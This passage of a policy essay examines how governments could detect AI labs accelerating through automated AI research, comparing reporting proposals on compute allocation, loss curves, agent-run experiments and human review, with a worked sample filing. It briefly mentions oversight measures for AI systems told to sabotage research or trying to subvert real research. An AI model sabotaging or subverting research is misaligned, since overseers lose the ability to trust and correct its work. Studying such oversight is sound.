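Automated research may have contributed to the change but is unlikely to have started it, because the trend broke in February and OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers until June. Agents could have had more influence on the later models. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of discoveries about training as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

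It is also unclear how much the fall in loss has sped up improvement in the finished models' capabilities. In a note of 5 December, METR tried to explain why OpenAI's loss had broken from its trend while two capability indexes had not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output.

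Compute reports could have helped separate these explanations. OpenAI didn't publish the training compute behind its figures, and Raschka wrote that he would love to see the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis. The European Commission may be able to draw that chart, because OpenAI should have notified it of every model above 10^25 FLOP put on the EU market since August 2025. If the compute totals rose steeply in 2026, larger runs explain at least part of the fall; otherwise, better algorithms or data are more likely.

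The Commission still couldn't tell from the totals whether people or AI agents had found the better methods, because a lab could file the same notice after two years of human work as after six months of work by agents.

The same doubt applies to Anthropic. The thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration might have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later. The EU's totals include reinforcement learning but don't list it separately, so they could support this explanation only if the additional training was large enough to stand out in the totals.

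### Would acceleration still need more compute?

Compute reports might still reveal progress from better algorithms, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Experiments already use most of a leading lab's research compute. If faster research needs more experiments, an accelerating lab would eventually have to get more chips, which a government could see.

Economists ask whether compute and research labour are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a lab with more agents can manage with fewer experiments by designing and choosing them better. More agents achieve little without more experiments if the two are complements, because the lab eventually has to test its ideas at scale.

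Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used four labs' spending between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily compute can substitute for researchers. Compute became cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and the labs used about 2.6% more compute per employee for each 1% rise in researchers' wages relative to the price of compute. This suggests that compute and researchers are close substitutes.

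Their second model gives the opposite answer. It assumes that experiments have to grow along with a lab's best AI models, so the number of experiments near the size of the best model is what matters. The estimate then falls to about zero, the value for perfect complements. Whitfill and Wu don't know which model is right. They had only 27 data points, and they assumed that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI declined to rely on the same split.

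The second model also leaves a way around the bottleneck. It counts experiments with the formula

experiments = x × research compute / training compute

where x measures how far a lab can extrapolate from small tests. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the full run is a reliable guide, x is 1,000. A lab with equal amounts of research and training compute could then run 1,000 useful experiments. If its agents learned to get the same information from experiments half that size, it could run 2,000 without any more compute. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, which assumes that AI systems are no better at this than people.

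Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that agents may not be able to shrink experiments very far. Some of the most valuable changes look modest in small models, so a lab may have to use a lot of compute before it recognises their value. Davidson still expects extra labour to help at first, even if compute stays fixed.

Even if every speed-up needs more experiments, a lab can run them without buying chips, as the hypothetical lab did when it took chips from customers. OpenAI has made a large shift within its research compute, saying in a July 2026 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues that the share going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration.

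The reply is stronger over a longer period, because a lab can move chips from serving customers to research only once. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more compute or people if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity from a model line that had improved by 16 points. That is about 9% a point, and probably an overestimate. If the true figure is 9% or less, a lasting acceleration would still need more chips for now, although the gain per point has been rising.

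A government could use this only if it knew how much compute each lab used for research, and neither the EU's notices nor the state laws require labs to report that. Even if officials had that figure, they would have to distinguish an AI-driven increase from the rapid growth that was normal before agents did much research.

### Changing what triggers a report

Two 2024 papers set out the early positions on compute thresholds. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but thought it the best available first filter. They wanted regulators to use it to decide which models to examine, not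 which safety measures to require.

The simplest response to better algorithms is to lower the threshold. If efficiency triples every year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two to cover equally capable models. With tenfold yearly gains, it would have to fall to 10^24 after two years. The EU could lower its threshold, but Commerce could not under the FRONTIER Act.

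A lower threshold would bring in smaller developers, and the schedule would be wrong for some of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year in the largest runs but only 1.5-fold in small ones. Lowering the threshold would do little to reveal acceleration at the leading labs, which are already covered. If the threshold fell just below 10^24 FLOP, the hypothetical lab might have to report thousands of individual experiments, and officials would have to work out which mattered.

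A capability trigger would respond directly to better algorithms. Pachocki has proposed one based partly on loss, in which developers would agree on "common limits" and not cross each one until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki intended the limits to restrict development, but a regulator could use the same measurement to decide when a report is due.

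Labs would first need a common way to measure loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one lab divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, they would report losses of 0.70 and 0.54 per token. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but a lab could still make its score look worse on purpose. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable.

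Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this point when he published the company's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that a limit on pre-training would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

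Ivanov estimated how much progress a loss limit would miss. Among 19 reasoning models with public weights, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year even when the base model's loss stayed the same, about half the rate at which the best such models improved. The proportion could differ at the leading labs, especially if a limit gave them a reason to concentrate on other methods.

Regular measurements would be more useful than a reporting threshold for detecting acceleration, because a lab crosses a threshold only once, while a dated series of scores shows how fast its models are improving. OpenAI's chart showed a change of pace that no compute report had made public. Officials would also need capability tests to cover reinforcement learning.

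The third option is to cover companies instead of models. A lab that spent enough on AI research would have to report even if it never made a large training run. Current laws only partly do this, because the main duties in California's law and the FRONTIER Act apply only to a company with both a model above 10^26 FLOP and enough revenue. A test based on research spending alone would remove both conditions. It would keep the leading labs covered even if their next models needed much less compute, though it might miss a small company that made a major discovery cheaply.

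## What would a report have to contain to reveal acceleration?

To reveal acceleration, a report would need to show how much compute a lab gives to research, how much of that research its AI systems do, and how fast its models are improving. No law now in force requires labs to report figures for any of these. American companies have no broad duty even to tell the public about alarming new abilities in their models, as Merken and Scarcella explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026).

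Several proposals from 2026 would fill this gap. They overlap a good deal on what to measure but differ on who should see the figures and whether the law should require reporting.

### Fourteen measures of automated research

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of how far AI systems have taken over AI research and of the consequences. Four concern oversight: how often a lab's checks catch an AI system told to sabotage research, how models behave in tests for misalignment, how many defects people find in AI-made work, and how often AI systems have tried to subvert real research. These would help a government judge whether people still controlled the research, but a lab could double the speed of its research without any of the four changing.

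The other ten measures could change when a lab speeds up. The table shows what to expect if a lab adds chips for its agents, takes chips away from serving customers, or finds better ways to use the chips it has. "Later" means a measure changes only after the research produces results. The three middle columns are inferences from what each measure counts, and the warnings in the last column come from the paper.

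| Measure | Adds chips | Takes chips from customers | Finds better methods | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Later | Later | Later | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| AI alone compared with people, and with people using AI | Later | Later | Later | Results depend on how skilled the people are |
| Compute needed for a fixed test score | Later | Later | Yes | Doesn't show what caused the gain |
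| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Staff get used to the tools and underrate them |
| AI's part in major decisions | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Staff may play down AI's role |
| How researchers spend their time | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Company priorities also change |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Hiring may rise until automation is nearly complete |
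| Split of compute between uses | Yes | Yes | No | More efficient software also changes the split |
| Compute's share of research spending | Yes | Yes | No | Higher chip prices also raise it |
| What agents may do without approval | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Staff may approve requests without really checking |

Chan and colleagues suggest four of the 14 metrics for confidential reporting to governments: AI's role in major decisions, attempts at subversion, how compute is allocated, and compute's share of research spending (the "capital share"). None of these measures how fast AI is progressing, so a lab's filings might not show gains from better training methods.

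Much of this problem would be solved if reports also included the compute needed to reach a fixed test score. The paper rates that figure as less commercially sensitive than how a lab splits its compute, and as moderately to highly feasible to collect. The main drawback is that a lab might have to train extra models just to measure the gain.

The capital share is easier to report because companies already track research spending for their budgets and taxes. However, it is a blunt measure, because it moves little when compute already makes up most of a lab's research spending. Public figures for 2024 suggest that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute out of $7.81 billion on research and development, a capital share of 64%. If the company had doubled its research compute and changed nothing else, the share would have risen to 78%. The same doubling at a lab with a 90% share would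 have raised it only to 95%.

A report would rely on surveys for information about AI's part in major decisions. Each time a lab launched a large training run or divided compute among its teams, the people responsible would record what AI had contributed, such as proposing the options or making a recommendation that they adopted with few changes. The surveys could reveal a kind of automation that compute figures miss, because a model needs very little compute to choose which of two projects gets 10,000 chips. The answers would be hard to compare across labs, since each lab would judge the importance of AI's advice differently.

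Most of the measures record automation that has already happened, and they could miss the most important change. Chan and colleagues describe a lab that has automated nearly everything but still relies on people for one task, such as setting the direction of research. Its filings would show heavy automation, but progress might be no faster than before. If AI then took over that last task, progress could speed up dramatically while the figures barely changed.

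### Filings that the law would require

The most detailed plan for a mandatory report is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law published in August 2026. It adapts two reports that publicly traded companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), one quarterly and one soon after a major event.

Each quarter, a lab would report the share of compute it devoted to autonomous work in each of four categories of AI research. Congress would set the categories, and regulators would write the measurement rules. Labs could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work their AI agents had done, but only to supplement figures that someone else could check. Labs would also report what fraction of the agents' output a person had examined. If a lab discovered a material change in how automated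 its research was, it would have four business days to report it.

The blueprint would cover any developer that has begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A lab that met both thresholds would have to report even if it sold nothing, which is not true under California's law or the FRONTIER Act. But a lab that needed less than 10^26 FLOP for its best model could still avoid reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects regulators to adjust the threshold and eventually replace it with one based on capabilities.

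The four-day notice depends on the word "material", which the blueprint doesn't define in numbers. In securities law, a fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. That test is too narrow for acceleration, because a lab's research could double in speed well before its revenue showed any effect. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, OReilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI incidents and a standing section on AI to companies' actual SEC filings, but it too focuses on material impacts rather than "abstract capabilities". A rule about acceleration would be better with a numerical threshold, such as a rise of ten percentage points in the share of compute going to autonomous research.

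The group followed up in late October with a proposal that would require developers to tell the federal government whether they use their own AI to build new models, and how extensively, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). Every leading lab would answer yes, so the useful information would be how extensively they do it. The proposal was well timed. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, was then shaping the government's relationship with developers.

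### Disclosure without a mandate

Fist and colleagues want labs to disclose far more than this, though mostly voluntarily. Their list covers general AI capabilities, abilities relevant to AI research, how each company uses automation, how it manages the risks, and the written principles it trains its models to follow. On automation, labs would report how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people, how often people review each kind of task, and how far in-house models are ahead of public ones.

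Fist and colleagues recommend that Congress require disclosure about risk management, incidents and the models' written principles, but not about capabilities or the extent of automation. For those, they want employees and industry bodies to press companies to share information as openly as they once did. OpenAI published the design and training method of GPT-3 in 2020, and Google published detailed research in 2022 on how compute and data affect a model's abilities.

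A month later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups took the opposing view in a letter to Senate leaders. They welcomed the labs' recent promises of transparency but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

Experience since then gives both sides some support. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about their own automation than any law required, including agents' working hours, pretraining loss and the share of research compute that AI-led work used. But each company chose its own measures and dates, so outsiders can't easily compare the results. Anthropic also withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative about its acceleration. Voluntary disclosure seems to be a good way to learn which figures are useful but a poor way to get the same figures every quarter. A lab is also most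 likely to stop publishing when its figures become alarming, which is when a government would most need them.

In an April 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues list questions for labs to answer in public documents or confidential reports. They ask what in-house models do, whether those models usually work for minutes or days without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Only a few of the answers would be numbers. One is the share of the company's internal inference that goes to models used for sensitive work such as AI research. That share could stay at 90% while total internal inference doubled, so a reader would also need the total.

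OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal law that would have developers share measurements of recursive self-improvement, by which it means AI speeding up AI development. They would share these with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing advanced AI. CAISI would develop the methods, and outside assessors it certified would periodically check the results. OpenAI doesn't specify any measurements and argues that policymakers lack reliable ones. That was a fair description of the science, but a law could start by requiring developers to report how they split their compute while CAISI developed better measures.

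### A public report every two weeks

The scheme with the most frequent reports is in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which suggests that each lab publish its split of compute every two weeks. The reports are meant to let labs prove that they have slowed down by moving compute from making models more capable to serving customers. The same figures would also reveal a move in the other direction. In the paper's example, a lab that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its compute for research that improves capabilities, while a lab that is deliberately slowing uses 20% for such research and 51% for customers.

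A lab would first record the chip-hours used by every job on its chips, the type of chip and who started the job. Because some chips are much faster than others, it would convert the hours to a common unit and publish the conversion rates. AI systems and staff would sort the jobs into categories. The lab would publish the totals with an estimate of the error, and an outside auditor would check them.

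Under Dean and Larsen's plan, the job record of an experiment would identify any agent that started it, and the record of an agent's work would list the research jobs it launched. The published totals leave out these links, which a lab could use to calculate how much of its experimental compute agents controlled. That figure is close to the one Fist and colleagues want, and it is probably the most useful single addition to a report on the split of compute.

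If a lab moved chips from customers to research on 1 July, its first two-week report would show the change in mid-July. Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's scheme, the lab would notify the government within about a week if it considered the change material. Otherwise, officials would find out from the quarterly filing, some time after 30 September.

### A sample filing

The hypothetical lab from earlier sections, which moves half of its customers' compute to agents and experiments in summer, shows what such a report could reveal. Earlier sections assumed that agents ran all the small experiments, but here people start some of them, as they would at a real lab. The first five rows of the table show how the lab divides its compute, and the others add figures from the proposals.

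| Item | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute, in FLOP | 3.1 × 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^27 |
| Serving customers | 50% | 25% |
| Large training run | 25% | 25% |
| Running in-house agents | 2.5% | 5% |
| Experiments | 22.5% | 45% |
| Experimental compute that agents started | 40% | 70% |
| Tokens served to customers (spring = 100) | 100 | 98 |
| Research staff | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Agents' code changes that a person reviewed | 60% | 35% |
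| Compute needed to match the previous quarter's best model | 76% | 58% |

The breakdown of compute by use shows that research grew from half of the lab's compute to three quarters, and that compute for agents and experiments doubled. In spring, the lab used a twentieth as much compute for in-house agents as for customers, and by summer a fifth as much. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing these two uses because a company that was simply growing would probably use more compute for both.

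If the filing contained nothing else, there would be several possible explanations other than acceleration. The lab might have lost customers and given its idle chips to researchers. It might have hired many more researchers, or its existing ones might have had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. A new rule might also have forced the lab to withdraw a product. In all these cases, AI systems might be doing no more of the research than before.

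The next three rows rule out most of these explanations. The lab served almost as many tokens as before with half the compute, so it had become more efficient and hadn't lost its customers. Its research staff grew by only 2%. Experiments that people started used 13.5% of the lab's compute in both quarters, while those that agents started rose from 9% to 31.5%, so agents account for the whole increase.

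The fall in human review is consistent with acceleration. If reviewers checked the same number of changes each quarter while agents produced about 70% more, the reviewed share would drop from 60% to 35%. But the lab might also have moved reviewers to other work, so a filing should give the number of changes as well as the percentage reviewed.

Only the last row shows that progress was faster. In spring, the lab could match its previous best model with 76% of the compute, and in summer the figure was 58%. Four quarters at the spring rate would make its methods about three times as efficient, while four at the summer rate would make them about nine times as efficient. At the summer rate, the threefold gain would take six months instead of a year. If the figure had stayed at 76%, the filing would have shown that the lab had automated much more of its research without speeding up.

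Even the complete filing leaves some doubt about the cause. A person may have thought of the idea that an agent then tested. Research takes time to pay off, so the summer's improvement may have come from work people did in spring. It may also reflect one lucky discovery, in which case the figure in the next filing could return to 76%. If measurement error made the lab's estimate for summer 30% too low, the true figure would be about 83%, and progress would have slowed.

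An official could reasonably conclude from these two filings that automation had risen sharply and that the lab had probably accelerated. The official would then have good reason to ask the lab which discoveries had produced the gain and who had made them. Several more quarters of similar figures would make it much less likely that a single discovery or a measurement error explained the results.

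### Trade secrets

Competitors would learn a lot from the sample filing. A jump in experiments might suggest that the lab was pursuing a new idea, and a rise in pre-training could reveal a new model months before its release. Chan and colleagues rate how a lab divides its compute as highly sensitive information and note that many leading companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024.

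The simplest solution is to keep the filings confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation would exempt them from freedom of information requests and publish only combined figures and summaries about safety and oversight. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs publish rounded or relative figures, delay the sensitive ones, and give the details to regulators or to outside experts under non-disclosure agreements. A percentage reveals less than a total in FLOP but still shows whether compute has shifted from serving customers to research.

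Fist and colleagues think companies exaggerate the problem. They argue that most leading labs in the United States and China already understand the general science, so publishing it would change little. They accept that information about a particular company's automation is more sensitive, but think the public interest in it outweighs the commercial harm. They would still keep some recent breakthroughs secret.

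How publication would affect competition between labs is less clear. Charnock and colleagues worry that a company might automate faster if it saw a rival moving compute to in-house use. OpenAI argues that a lack of shared measurements could also intensify competition. Either could happen, depending on whether a lab overestimates or underestimates its rivals. Confidential filings would keep rivals from seeing such a move, but labs would still lack shared measurements.

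### Where research ends and other work begins

Labs would have to sort their computing into categories that overlap. A customer's conversation may later become training data, for example, and a safety test may show how to make a model more capable. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, and put customer work that feeds into training in a separate category. They admit that they can't give a precise definition.

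Small differences in how internal inference is defined could look like acceleration. Dean and Larsen count both the work of coding agents and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning as internal inference. Chan and colleagues list internal inference by agents separately from the later stages of training. Under the first definition, a lab that greatly expanded reinforcement learning would report a rise in internal inference even if it had no more agents than before. Regulators would have to choose one definition, and a lab that changed its categories should recalculate its earlier figures.

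To discourage labs from hiding capabilities research under another name, Dean and Larsen would have them describe about 30 projects from outside that category. The lab would choose the projects at random, with larger ones more likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute in the sampled group were wrongly labelled, the chance of catching at least one example would be

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%.

If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would fall to about 45%. Both figures assume that a reader could recognise a mislabelled project from the lab's description of it.

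### Honest figures

Chan and colleagues point out that a lab might understate its automation because it feared that the government would intervene. A lab might also overstate it to impress investors. To make labs less afraid to disclose, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that no company be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone. A company that corrected its own mistake in good faith would also be protected, but one that knowingly lied or failed to keep records would not. A truthful filing could still hurt a lab, because regulators could tighten its reporting duties in response or find that it had broken its own safety rules.

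Dean and Larsen want labs to publish their figures in documents that carry penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety frameworks that California requires and later move to financial reports or a dedicated regulation. They expect the risk of penalties to make chief executives and boards check their own companies more carefully. Even if the leadership were honest, employees could still conceal work from their superiors or do some of it on computers outside the company's records.

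An outside auditor can use cloud bills to check whether a lab has left chips out of its total. To check what each job was for, the auditor needs to see the jobs themselves and talk to the people who ran them. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method wouldn't withstand a determined attempt to cheat, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, an auditor could confirm the sample lab's shift of 25 points from customers to research, but the rise in compute for running agents, from 2.5% to 5%, would be too small to confirm.

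### The work of writing and reading the reports

Reporting how they split their compute would probably take labs little work, but other measures would take more. A lab would need new software to record how researchers spend their time, and researchers might object to the surveillance. Intensive tests of in-house models also take compute and staff time, so Charnock and colleagues suggest running them after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

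Americans for Responsible Innovation would limit the burden by requiring reports from only a handful of well-funded developers. A company that spends billions of dollars on compute each quarter could easily afford to have a few employees work on a quarterly filing. Reporting every two weeks would take more work, especially if people had to check how the software had sorted the jobs. Publishing the automatic totals every two weeks and auditing them every quarter might be enough.

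Reviewing the reports may be harder for the government than writing them is for the labs. If five labs reported quarterly, a small team could read all 20 filings a year, but it would need people with the experience to recognize an implausible explanation and know what to ask next. AI labs most want to hire those same people. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes federal teams to test models and a dedicated team to examine each lab's safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, and to place some of its staff inside the leading companies. Staff inside the companies could see changes in research as they happened instead of waiting for a report.

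Publishing the figures would reduce the government's need for experts, because academics, journalists and rival labs could examine them too. This is a good reason to publish at least the broad split of compute, even if the details stay confidential. OpenAI wants CAISI to build up its staff and credibility first and take on new duties gradually. That is sensible for a new institution, but OpenAI also hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.
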